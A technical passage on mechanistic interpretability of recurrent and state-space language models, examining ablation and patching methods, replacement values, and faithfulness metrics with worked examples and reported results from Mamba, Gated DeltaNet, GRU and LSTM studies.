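On average over 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the subject's last token in early and middle layers, and at the prompt's last token in later layers. The researchers then restored three quantities from inside the recurrent layers, each across windows of ten layers. Restoring the readout from the state had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt. Restoring the output gate had its largest effect at the subject's last token, but it was very weak. Restoring the layer's full output mattered in both places.

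They also restored the residual stream at one token while holding one of the three quantities there at its corrupted value in every layer. At the subject's last token, blocking the output did the most damage, followed by the gate and then the readout. They concluded that the output projection, the weight matrix W_o at the end of the layer, has the largest role in recalling a fact.

The experiment does not support so specific a conclusion. The layer computes its output as

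o = W_o (s × g)

where s is the readout, g is the gate, and the multiplication is channel by channel. Blocking o therefore blocks both s and g. The researchers tried to correct for this by subtracting the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o, and a clear effect remained at the subject's last token. But W_o is a fixed matrix, so restoring s and g together would restore o exactly. The remainder must come from the way the two combine, either in this multiplication or in later layers.

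Suppose that in one channel the readout s and the gate g are both 1 on the corrupted prompt, while on the clean prompt s = 3 and g = 2. Restoring s alone raises their product by 2, restoring g alone raises it by 1, and restoring both raises it by 5. Testing the readout and the gate only separately can therefore underestimate the effect of each.

Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted false facts into the model by editing a single weight matrix. Edits to W_o worked best, but edits to the matrices that feed the gate or the convolution also succeeded in many early and middle layers. So a successful edit at some location is poor evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

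### Timestep against output: the state sink

In many transformers, attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of a text, called an attention sink. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, study a counterpart in Mamba, the state sink. Some units have an unusually large timestep Δ at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the start-of-text marker, so they keep less of their old state there.

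Jiang and Zhang measured the average timestep signal of each channel in Mamba-1 and each head in Mamba-2 on four classes of token: the opening marker, newlines, punctuation and words that follow a space. They counted a channel or head as an opening-marker specialist if its signal rose above its level on ordinary tokens by more than a fixed threshold for the opening marker, but not for any of the other three classes. In the models they intervened on, these specialists made up 19% to 29% of Mamba-1's channels and 5% to 8% of Mamba-2's heads.

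They then changed the specialists in all layers of four models, two from each family, and recorded the increase in prediction loss in nats. They measured it separately over the first eight tokens after the opening marker and at the positions where the next token is a newline. The table gives both measurements on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Timestep "zeroed" | Timestep set to its median | Output silenced |
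|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M, after opening marker | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1 130M, newlines | 0.93 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B, after opening marker | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B, newlines | 0.03 | 3.03 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, after opening marker | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, newlines | −0.08 | −0.03 | 3.74 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, after opening marker | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |
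| Mamba-2 2.7B, newlines | 0.16 | 0.16 | 7.32 |

In Mamba-2, changing the timestep signal that Jiang and Zhang used to select the heads moves the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raises it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads therefore matter, but the loss depends little on whether their timesteps respond to particular tokens. They are also not the only important heads, since an almost entirely different set has at least as large an effect after the opening marker.

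Jiang and Zhang preregistered the design of their main experiment and added this comparison afterwards. The comparison does not show what the heads contribute, because silencing a head's output removes its recurrent memory, its response to the current token and the effect of its output gate together.

### What "delta_zero" does in each architecture

The first column of results comes from an intervention that Jiang and Zhang call delta_zero. It is a different operation in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, so the column's results for the two architectures are not directly comparable.

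A Mamba layer computes the timestep Δ by adding a learned bias to a signal from the current token, then applying softplus, a smooth function that makes any number positive. The timestep sets both the decay, exp(ΔA) with A negative, and the size of the write, which is proportional to Δ. For example, if the bias is −2, a boundary token supplies a signal of 2.5, and A is −1, then the timestep is softplus(0.5) = 0.97 and the decay is exp(−0.97) = 0.38.

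In Mamba-2, delta_zero removes only the token's contribution to the timestep. The bias of −2 remains, so the timestep becomes softplus(−2) = 0.13 and the decay becomes 0.88. The head still decays its state and writes to it, but at the same rate for every token.

In Mamba-1, delta_zero sets the final value of the timestep, including its bias, to zero. The decay becomes 1 and the write becomes 0, which freezes the state. Doing this at every token keeps the state at its starting value of zero. The channel can still pass on the current token through a direct connection that bypasses the state, but it has no recurrent memory. This probably explains why delta_zero hurts Mamba-1's performance nearly as much as silencing the output on the tokens after the opening marker.

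Setting the timestep to its median makes the comparison fairer because the units in both architectures then keep writing at a typical rate. After the opening marker, this raises the loss by 0.30 to 0.39 nats in Mamba-1 and by less than 0.1 in Mamba-2. Much of the apparent difference between the architectures on this measure therefore comes from delta_zero having a different meaning in each. On newlines, the median setting still raises the larger Mamba-1 model's loss by 3.03 nats. Jiang and Zhang draw no conclusion from the Mamba-1 newline results because ablating randomly chosen channels sometimes did more damage than ablating the specialists.

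The timestep may matter more in other tasks. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) examines how Mamba retrieves an item when the question comes long before the relevant text, so the layer has to identify the item as relevant when it arrives. Replacing the gates with their values from a run in which the item was flagged improved accuracy, and the gains grew as more layers were included. Replacing each layer's whole input, which also changes what the layer writes and reads out, produced almost the same pattern, so the gates seem to account for most of the improvement. Jiang and Zhang measured the damage from making the timestep uniform, so the small effects they found in Mamba-2 do not rule out large gains from better timestep values.

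### Opening a gate and closing it

Jiang and Zhang also set the output gate to fixed values. In Mamba-1, setting the gate's side signal to 0 closes the gate. Setting it to 1 fixes the gate at SiLU(1) = 0.73, so the channel passes on 73% of its readout at every token, even where the model would normally suppress it.

In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, closing the specialists' gates raised the loss after the opening marker by 3.8 nats more than closing those of random channels. Fixing the signal at 1 raised it by 26.6 nats more. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the differences were 2.1 and 19.9 nats. Jiang and Zhang take the larger effect as a sign that the layer's selective gating matters, not just its constant activity.

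However, lost information alone can't explain 26.6 nats. Mamba's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. To do worse, a model has to assign very low probabilities to the correct tokens. Opening the gates evidently sends later layers signals that make the model assign high probabilities to wrong tokens. Closing the gates is the better test of what the channels contribute, while opening them shows how much harm their unsuppressed output can do.

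The pattern differs in Mamba-2, where the fixed setting multiplies the readout by exactly 1. Relative to random heads, closing the gates had a larger effect than opening them in the 1.3-billion-parameter model (1.1 nats against 0.6), but a smaller effect in the 2.7-billion-parameter model (1.8 against 2.5).

### Swapping part of the state

To replace one item in a state without changing the rest, researchers look for a subspace (a set of directions in the state) that holds only that item. They learn a rotation of the state, copy some of the rotated coordinates from another run, and rotate back. If they have found the right subspace, the model should behave as if only that item had changed.

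In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) show that such subspaces need not exist. They trained GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM with a single state) to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Networks of every size reached at least 95% accuracy. The researchers then tried to change individual symbols in the state at the end of the input. The table shows how often the network repeated the altered sequence correctly.

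| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one subspace per symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap one subspace per pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change a symbol at its own magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol at every position and mark the position by magnitude, much as the single number 0.352 can store the digits 3, 5 and 2. Swapping this number for another replaces all three digits, and there is no smaller subspace to swap. But adding 0.03 changes only the 5, to an 8. The third intervention makes the equivalent change to the GRU's state by subtracting a learned vector for the old symbol and adding one for the new symbol, both scaled to suit the position.

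When the network starts to repeat the sequence, the first symbol has the largest magnitude and determines the output. The network then receives that symbol as its next input and removes it from the state, which exposes the second symbol. Csordás and colleagues call these layered states "onion representations".

The state may therefore contain an item even when a subspace swap fails. A successful intervention also doesn't show how the network stores the item, since the magnitude-based edit works even in the largest networks, where each symbol has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suspect that other gated recurrent networks and state space models can also store items by magnitude, but they tested only small GRUs on this one task.

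Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied subspace swaps to GRUs and LSTMs that had learned to count. The network receives between 1 and 20 tokens, followed by a trigger, and must then produce the same number of response tokens. It could do this by keeping a count that goes up before the trigger and down after it. If it does, copying in a count of 7 from another run during the response phase should make it produce exactly 7 more tokens.

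In the LSTMs, the researchers swapped values in both the memory cell and the output, because if they had changed only the cell, the gates at the next time step would still have used the old output.

The swaps worked well when the input and response tokens were different. They were much more reliable than swapping individual neurons. In one LSTM with a 20-dimensional state, two neurons closely tracked the count, but swapping both produced the expected behaviour only 39.9% of the time.

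When the network used the same token for input and response, rotated subspaces gave poor results in GRUs. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the state as well as rotate it. Accuracy rose above 95% under the assumption that the network keeps a single count, but also under the assumption that it keeps separate totals for the input and the response. The single count is the difference between those totals, so a flexible map can construct either description from the other. The high accuracy shows that an experimenter can control the count, but not which of the two methods the network uses.

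*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) tests Mamba by copying selected activation dimensions from one input to another and, separately, by setting them to zero. Dimensions chosen with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few active features, scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. Those chosen with simple classifiers scored 0.55 and 0.42. The paper attributes the low sufficiency scores to cooperation between several circuits. The GRU results suggest another possible explanation, that the chosen dimensions capture only part of how the model stores the information.

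### What current tools expose in Gated DeltaNet

A hook is a point in a model's code where a researcher can read or replace an activation. TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, provides hooks for the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next, and lists them in the documentation of its *gated_delta_net module*. They cover:

- the layer's input and its final output
- the queries (which read from the state), keys and values, before and after the short convolution
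- the edit strength β and the logarithm of the decay
- the output of the recurrence, and the side signal that gates it

With these hooks, a researcher can choose between the two ways of deleting a write in Gated DeltaNet. Setting β to zero at a token cancels both the erasure and the addition of the new value, while setting only the value to zero leaves the erasure in place. Setting both β and the logarithm of the decay to zero leaves the state unchanged at that token.

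The list has no hook for the state itself, so replacing the whole state or swapping a subspace needs custom code. The internal hooks also work only when the model processes a given text in one pass. When it generates text token by token, only the hooks on the layer's input and output are active.

TransformerLens can also calculate how much each token contributes to each later one, which a knockout like that of Endy and colleagues would require. For an earlier token j and a later token i, it multiplies the match between i's query and j's key by β_j and by all the decays between the two tokens. The result is approximate, according to the documentation, because the layer rescales queries and keys after the hooks record them.

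The formula also omits the delta rule's erasure. Even after a later token has completely overwritten what token j stored, the formula still gives j its full decayed weight. An exact calculation would replace each decay α_t with α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ). Without that correction, a knockout could subtract information that the state no longer holds.

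## Zero, mean and resampled replacement values

After choosing where to intervene, an experimenter has to choose what to insert. Every replacement value removes information that the activation carried about the current prompt, an effect that Li and Janson (2024) call deletion in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It also adds information that does not belong to that prompt, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model respond as if it had read a different text, or combine signals in ways that never occurred in training. To test a circuit, an experimenter wants to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

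| Replacement | Value inserted |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every prompt |
| Mean | The activation's average over many prompts |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random from the same task |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a near copy of the prompt with a different answer |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's output closest to normal on average |

Many researchers use "resampling" to mean replacing an activation with its value from another prompt, whether that prompt is random or a near copy of the current one. Li and Janson separate the two cases because a value from a random prompt removes all the information the activation carried about the current prompt, while a value from a near copy keeps the information the two prompts share.

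### Zero in a state, a write and a gate

Mamba starts every text with a recurrent state of zero, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu note is equivalent to having no earlier context. In the one-number example with a decay of 0.9 and a write of 1 at every token, zeroing the state after token 5 leaves 4.10 at token 10, the same value the layer normally holds at token 5. Zero is therefore a possible value for the state, but setting the state to zero leaves the layer with the memory of a much shorter text.

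Zeroing one layer's recurrent state erases what that layer has stored, but the layers below it still supply inputs that reflect all the text so far. Restarting the whole model would clear those layers too. In ordinary training, a layer's state is empty only at the start of a text, so the model was not trained on an empty state combined with the inputs that arrive at, say, token 500.

Zero is a milder replacement for a write because the layer adds its writes to the state, so a write of zero just lets the existing content decay. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) compared deleting a write with replacing it. Young trained a sparse autoencoder on the states of single Gated DeltaNet heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each dictionary entry is a matrix with the same structure as a write, the product of one key-like and one value-like vector. Wherever an entry was active, Young ran the model with the normal write deleted,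 with the entry in its place, and with a random matrix in its place. Deletion here removes only the new value, so the layer still erases the old association.

Young measured how far each change moved the model's final probabilities at 4,851 positions. At 89.5% of them, the dictionary entry changed the output least and the random matrix changed it most, with deletion in between. In a separate test on 20 passages, deleting the writes at every token where a certain class of entries was active raised the loss by 0.005 bits per token. Replacing them with random writes of matched size raised it by 0.226 bits. Both procedures remove the same writes, so nearly all the extra loss comes from what the random writes add.

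A gate behaves differently because it multiplies other quantities. Setting an LSTM's forget gate to zero erases the memory, setting its input gate to zero blocks the write, and setting its output gate to zero hides the memory from the rest of the network. These effects occur even if the gate carries no information. In the one-number example, the decay is 0.9 at every token of every text, yet setting it to zero at token 5 lowers the state at token 10 from 6.51 to 4.69. Replacing it with its mean, 0.9, correctly changes nothing, because this gate never varies.

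The effect of zero ablation also depends on how the code represents a gate. Setting the decay to zero clears the state, but setting the logarithm of the decay to zero makes the decay 1 and preserves the state. Setting a sigmoid's input to zero produces a gate of 0.5. Similarly, setting Mamba's timestep to zero freezes the state rather than clearing it.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that replacing a layer's output with zero removes both the average output and the variation around it, while replacing it with the mean removes only the variation. The two replacements should therefore have similar effects when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern when it ablated the 1% of units most involved in judging grammatical sentences. In five models whose average activations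 were almost zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.54. Measuring the average beforehand therefore shows whether the choice is likely to matter, and it will matter for a state that accumulates writes of the same sign.

"Zeroing a layer" can also mean different operations in different models. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, zeroing a Qwen layer sends its input straight to the next layer, which removes the layer's feed-forward part along with its recurrent part. In Falcon-H1, only the output of the recurrent path is zeroed. The paper therefore warns against comparing the size of the effects between the two models.

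### Means and token position

The typical value of an accumulating state changes from token to token, so a single mean is not typical at most tokens, even though it seems safer than zero. In the one-number example, the state is 1.0 at token 1, 4.1 at token 5 and 6.5 at token 10. Its mean over all ten tokens is 4.14, which is close to the true value at token 5 but wrong at almost every other token.

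Inserting this pooled mean at token 1 raises the state at token 10 from 6.51 to 7.73, a level it normally reaches at about token 14. Zeroing the state at token 1 instead lowers the state at token 10 by only 0.39, about a third as much change. None of the change from the pooled mean comes from deleting information, since every text in the example produces the same states.

Using a separate mean for each token position solves this problem. Suppose the model writes 2 to the state at token 3 in half the prompts and 0 in the other half, depending on which name the prompt contains. The average write is still 1, so the mean state at token 10 is still 6.51. The actual state is 6.99 for one name and 6.03 for the other. Inserting 6.51 removes only the 0.48 deviation from the mean that identifies the name. Inserting the pooled mean of 4.14 into the first group's prompts changes the state by 2.85, and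 about five-sixths of that change has nothing to do with the name.

Real states should show a similar problem. In the small Mamba-2 model that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured, the state grows with position when all layers are taken together, so a mean pooled over a long text will tend to be too large near the beginning and too small near the end. The states of individual heads with fast decays may stop growing early.

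Position-specific means require prompts whose tokens have the same role at each position. If token 9 is a name in one prompt and a preposition in another, the average of their activations represents neither. Researchers can instead align prompts by role, for example by averaging activations at the tokens that follow the second name, or align them at their last token. With either method, if the prompts differ in length, the recurrent states being averaged may have accumulated information from different numbers of tokens. The simplest solution is to use prompts with the same length and sentence structure.

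Even a well-aligned mean state may be unlike any state that the model produces. Suppose 100 prompts each store a different name under the same key in a Gated DeltaNet layer. The mean state holds a blend of all 100 names under that key. If the keys are also unrelated across prompts, the associations partly cancel, and the mean of 100 associations of size 1 has a size of only 0.1, far weaker than any real association.

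Replacing a gate with its mean can also change how a layer works. For example, a decay gate might stay at 1 for nine tokens and fall to 0 at the tenth, where a new sentence starts. The layer then keeps what was written at the first token intact through the ninth and clears it at the tenth. The gate's mean is 0.9. With the gate fixed at that value, 43% of what was written at the first token remains at the ninth and 39% at the tenth, so the layer can no longer hold information and then clear it.

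### Singular and plural units in an LSTM

Two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about the same LSTM, possibly because one of them used zero as a neutral value. The network has two layers of 650 units each and was trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. The researchers tested how it makes a verb agree with its subject. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy" despite the intervening "cars". The network is correct if it assigns a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet".

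In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn. Only two units, both in the second layer, reduced accuracy to around chance in the hard cases when zeroed. The table gives the results for sentences like the one above, with 600 sentences in each row. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

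| Subject and second noun | Full network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | – | – |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Zeroing unit 776 substantially impaired verb agreement only when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore called them the plural unit and the singular unit. Zeroing either one had little effect when the verb came soon after the subject. Other units carry the number of the most recent noun, and zeroing ten of them made the network significantly worse on these short sentences.

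Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied the same network with a different method. They started with a word vector midway between the subject's singular and plural forms, moved it to the actual form, and traced the effect on the verb through each gate and unit. The same two units stood out, but each was important for both singular and plural subjects. In every condition, each of the two contributed more than a randomly chosen unit at least 97% of the time.

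Lu and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from setting units to zero. This assumes that zero represents "neither singular nor plural", but the network may represent neutral number with some other value. Their explanation is still only a possible one, because their evidence comes from tracing influence, not from repeating the single-unit ablations with mean values.

The explanation fits what Lakretz and colleagues saw inside the units. The singular unit mainly opens its input gate for singular subjects and stores a negative value for them. Suppose, to simplify, that it holds −2 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one. Setting it to zero then gives singular subjects the plural value and leaves plural subjects unchanged, so the unit appears to matter only for singulars. Setting it to the mean, −1, shifts both values by the same amount, so the same unit appears to matter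 for both.

Lu and colleagues did use means in a second experiment, which tested whole paths through the network. The subject's path runs from its word vector into the first layer's memory, then into the second layer's, where it stays until the verb. To keep only this path, they calculated the new memory content normally at the subject and fixed the other gates and memory inputs at their averages over all samples. They chose averages because zeros would disable the sigmoid gates. If every forget gate were set to zero, for example, the subject's number would disappear at the next word even if the path carrying it were intact.

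The table shows accuracy on the same type of sentence. The last two columns show the reverse test, in which the researchers fixed one noun's path at its average values and let everything else run normally.

| Subject and second noun | Full network | Subject's path only | Without subject's path | Without second noun's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 95% | 71% | 77% | 95% |
| Singular, plural | 74% | 75% | 36% | 94% |
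| Plural, singular | 80% | 69% | 24% | 92% |
| Plural, plural | 97% | 68% | 66% | 91% |
| Mean | 87% | 70% | 51% | 93% |

Without the subject's path, the network follows the second noun. The separate rows show accuracy well above 50% when the two nouns agree in number and well below it when they differ. The mean of 51%, which Lu and colleagues describe as close to random guessing, hides this pattern. The network's use of the second noun also explains why removing that noun's path raises accuracy above that of the full network. The gains come entirely from sentences in which that noun has the wrong number.

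The subject's path alone gives 70%, clearly above chance but well short of 87%. The shortfall may come partly from information on other paths and partly from the fixed gates, which no longer adapt to the sentence. The experiment can't separate the two. In sentences with an added adverb, the subject's path alone gives 69%, compared with 96% for the full network.

### Replacing names with their averages in Mamba

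A mean can also represent one particular item, so that inserting it changes the answer to one the experimenter chose in advance. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did this with names in Mamba-370m. They averaged the signal entering the recurrence of layer 39 at the token after each name, because the layer stores the name there. Their prompts have five places for a name, three in the first sentence and two in the second, and they computed a separate mean for each name in each place from 50 to 100 examples.

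They then tried two ways of changing a name. First, they replaced the signal for "Lucas" with the average signal for "Martha", which they said worked adequately. Second, they subtracted the average for "Lucas" from the signal and added the average for "Martha". This made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time.

The signal in a given prompt is the name's average plus a remainder that reflects the rest of the sentence. Replacing the signal with an average discards the remainder, while subtracting one average and adding another keeps it. The second method isn't a full ablation, since the new value still depends on the prompt. Its success supports the researchers' hypothesis that the layer represents a name as a direction that can be added or removed.

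The averages also depended on position. An average taken at any of the first three places worked at the other two, but averages from the first and second sentences were much less interchangeable. The second sentence repeats names that have already appeared. In this model, the layer's convolution reaches only two tokens back, so it cannot detect the repetition. The third and fifth names both follow another name and the word "and", so the convolution receives similar input at both places. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that an earlier layer has already moved information between tokens. A single average for "Lucas" over all five places would have mixed first mentions with repeats and might have hidden the difference between them.

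### The best constant

Zero and the mean are both guesses at a neutral value. Li and Janson propose finding one by optimisation. For an activation A, their optimal ablation inserts the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; A = a), M(x))

where M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x; A = a) is its output with the activation fixed at a, and L is a measure of the difference between the two. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

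The optimal constant does the least average damage of any replacement value that is independent of the prompt. Inserting a random value is the same as choosing among constants at random, and the average damage from several constants can't be smaller than the damage from the best one. Zero, a mean and a random prompt's value all delete the same information as the optimal constant, so any extra damage they do must be spoofing. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero for the median component, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a random prompt's value.

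Optimal ablation has the same difficulty with position, because one constant used for a state at all tokens is again a compromise. In the one-number example, the value with the smallest squared error over tokens 1 to 10 is the pooled mean, 4.14. To avoid the compromise, the experimenter would have to train a separate constant for each position or intervene at only one position.

The size of a recurrent state creates another difficulty. A layer with 48 heads, each holding a 128-by-128 matrix, has 786,432 numbers to optimise, so the optimised constant might supply part of the answer. *S0 Tuning* (2026) adapts hybrid models to a task by training the starting states of their recurrent layers while keeping all the model's weights frozen. A state optimised for an ablation might likewise encode what the task's prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is always a name.

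The training objective affects how serious this is. Li and Janson's objective compares the ablated model with the intact one, so it does not reward a constant for correcting the model's mistakes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains the constant on the task's prediction loss, which does reward such corrections. It stops training when validation loss stops improving, which guards against memorising individual prompts but not against learning the general pattern of the task.

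### A resampled state carries a whole text

An advantage of using a state from another prompt, rather than zero or a mean, is that the model produced it. But that state summarises the donor prompt's whole text up to that point. If the donor is a random sentence, the experimenter replaces the names, the place, the object and the word order at once, and a change in the answer could come from any of them.

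The donor prompt also has to match the original in length. In the one-number example, replacing the state at token 10 with the state from the end of a five-token prompt lowers it from 6.51 to 4.10, even though every write in both prompts is identical. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso avoided this problem in their position-by-position tests by using only the three sentence templates in which the names fall at the same token positions.

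When two prompts are nearly identical, like the "Lucas" and "Martha" prompts, a switch to the donor's answer is easy to interpret. A negative result is less informative, because the donor state keeps everything that the two prompts share. For example, a state might be essential for recognising that the sentence calls for a name, but swapping it between two such sentences would not show this. Replacing it with zero, a mean or the state from a random donor could show it.

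In tasks with few possible answers, many random donors have the same answer as the original prompt. When the answer is either singular or plural, about half of them do, and inserting their states should have little effect. Averaging the results over many donors will then understate how much the state matters. Averaging results also differs from inserting the mean state. If two donors have values of +3 and −3, each run gets a definite grammatical number, but the mean of 0 may represent neither singular nor plural.

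A complete transplant of a recurrent layer includes the convolution's last three inputs as well as the state. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) copies both when it moves a processed prompt from one model to another. If an experimenter copies only the state, the computation for the next three tokens combines the donor's state with inputs from the end of the original prompt.

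The same paper describes an alternative for models with no matching state to copy. This method predicts the input the recurrent layer would have received at each token, then runs the layer's own update over those inputs. Experimenters could also build replacement states by feeding altered inputs through the recurrence from the first token. The resulting state would have accumulated the right amount for its position, which is hard to guarantee when averaging or editing a state directly.

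### Zeroed and swapped states in hybrids

Replacing the recurrent states in a hybrid model leaves the attention cache unchanged, so it still holds the original prompt. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used this to find out what each kind of memory contributes. They had the model process a context, changed its stored memory, and then asked it a question.

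One test kept the attention cache and set all the recurrent states to zero. The context contained either a short dictionary or an instruction to answer only in a certain language. Another test used two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, and combined the attention cache from one (the host) with the recurrent states from the other (the donor). The table shows how often the answer contained the right dictionary value and used the right language.

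| Model | States zeroed: dictionary value | States zeroed: requested language | Donor states: host's dictionary value | Donor states: donor's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64% | 1% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 5% | 100% | 87–89% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 85% | 25% | 100% | 71–72% |

With their memory intact, all five models found the dictionary value about 100% of the time. Zeroing the states lowered this to 64% in Falcon-H1-3B. With donor states from a context with a different dictionary, the model still gave the host's value every time. Zeroing therefore probably interfered with the lookup in some way other than erasing dictionary entries, though the drop alone would suggest that the states hold some of the dictionary. The comparison isn't exact, because the zeroing test required the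 answer's first word to be correct, while the donor test accepted the value anywhere in the answer.

When the states are zero, the models mostly ignore the language instruction. This could mean that the states specify the language, or that a model with empty states can't follow instructions properly. With donor states, the models answer in the donor's language, so the states must specify which language to use. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing leaves the two memories mismatched, and they present the swap as the more natural test.

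The swap also has limits. The dictionary value followed the attention cache, but the states could still contain a value that the cache overrides. The donor's states also change after the swap, because the model's attention layers bring in information from the host's context as it reads the question, and the recurrent layers above them write some of it into their states. To find out whether a model needs a piece of information from the context at all, an experimenter has to replace both the recurrent states and the attention cache.

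As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to compare zero, mean and resampled values on the recurrent state of a modern language model. The closest evidence comes from Afendulev and colleagues, who compared zeros with donor states but did not test a mean state, and from Young, who compared deleted writes with learned and random ones.

A software problem can also make two replacement values give the same result. Much of the public code for hybrid models uses an inserted recurrent state only when it processes one token at a time. If the experimenter supplies the whole question at once, the code ignores the inserted state and starts from zero without reporting an error, so an intended resampling experiment becomes a zero ablation. Afendulev and colleagues check for this by running the same question with the inserted state and with zeros, then comparing the logits. For one model, the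 largest difference was exactly 0 when they supplied the whole question at once and 12.1 when they supplied it one token at a time.

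## Faithfulness: does the circuit alone reproduce the behaviour?

Researchers use several formulas to measure faithfulness. The score depends on the replacement values as well as the circuit. In a recurrent model, it also depends on how far the scored token is from the ablated ones.

### The main formulas

Let F be the average score on a task, such as the logit difference. M is the intact model, and C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The simplest measure, which Kevin Wang and colleagues defined for their GPT-2 Small circuit, is the difference

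|F(M) − F(C)|

It is zero for a perfect match. But a difference of 1 is small if the intact model scores 20 and large if it scores 2, so *MIB* and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a ratio:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here ∅ is the model with every component ablated, and its score F(∅) is the floor. A circuit that scores at the floor gets 0, and one that matches the intact model gets 1. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that normally lower the score.

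Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the circuit scores 2. If the floor is 0, faithfulness is 2/4 = 0.50. If the floor is −4, it is 6/8 = 0.75. Both floors are realistic for the necklace sentence. Setting every activation to zero may make "Lucas" and "Martha" equally likely, which gives a floor near 0. Taking every activation from the "Martha" prompt makes the model favour "Martha" as strongly as the intact model favours "Lucas", which gives a floor near −4. Some researchers divide F(C) by F(M), which assumes a floor of 0.

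Changing the replacement value usually changes both the circuit's score and the floor. For example, suppose a model has two components that each add 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and subtract 2 on the corrupted one, and only the first is in the circuit. Under zero ablation, the circuit scores 2 and the floor is 0. Under resampling, the circuit scores 0 and the floor is −4. Faithfulness is 0.50 in both cases. The ratio is this stable only if the components' effects are additive and the experimenter uses the same replacement for the circuit's score and the floor.

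The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

KL = Σ p_M(y) log(p_M(y) / p_C(y))

where the sum runs over every token y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If an ablation makes "the" the most likely next word but leaves "Lucas" twenty times as probable as "Martha", the logit difference is still 3, while the KL divergence rises. This measure has no fixed upper limit, so *MechRL* (2026) normalises it by the divergence with every connection cut, which again makes the score depend on a floor.

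All these formulas score one circuit, and larger circuits tend to score higher. *MIB* therefore has each search method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and averages over them in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness ratio of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the intact model, including better performance. If faithfulness is 0.6 over half the range of sizes and 1.4 over the other half, CPR is a seemingly perfect 1.0, but CMD is 0.4 when it should be 0. Because the integrals run over the proportion of edges, circuits with under 5% of them account for only a twentieth of the range, although these are the circuits researchers most want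 to find. *MIB*'s four pretrained models are all transformers.

### One node for all tokens, or one per token

A circuit can include a component once for the whole prompt or separately at each token. Most search algorithms work on the whole prompt and add up each connection's effect over all tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. A connection that raises the score by 3 at one token and lowers it by 3 at another has a total of zero, so the search discards it. A connection that contributes 0.1 at each of 20 tokens has a total of 2, so it outranks one that contributes 1.5 at a single token.

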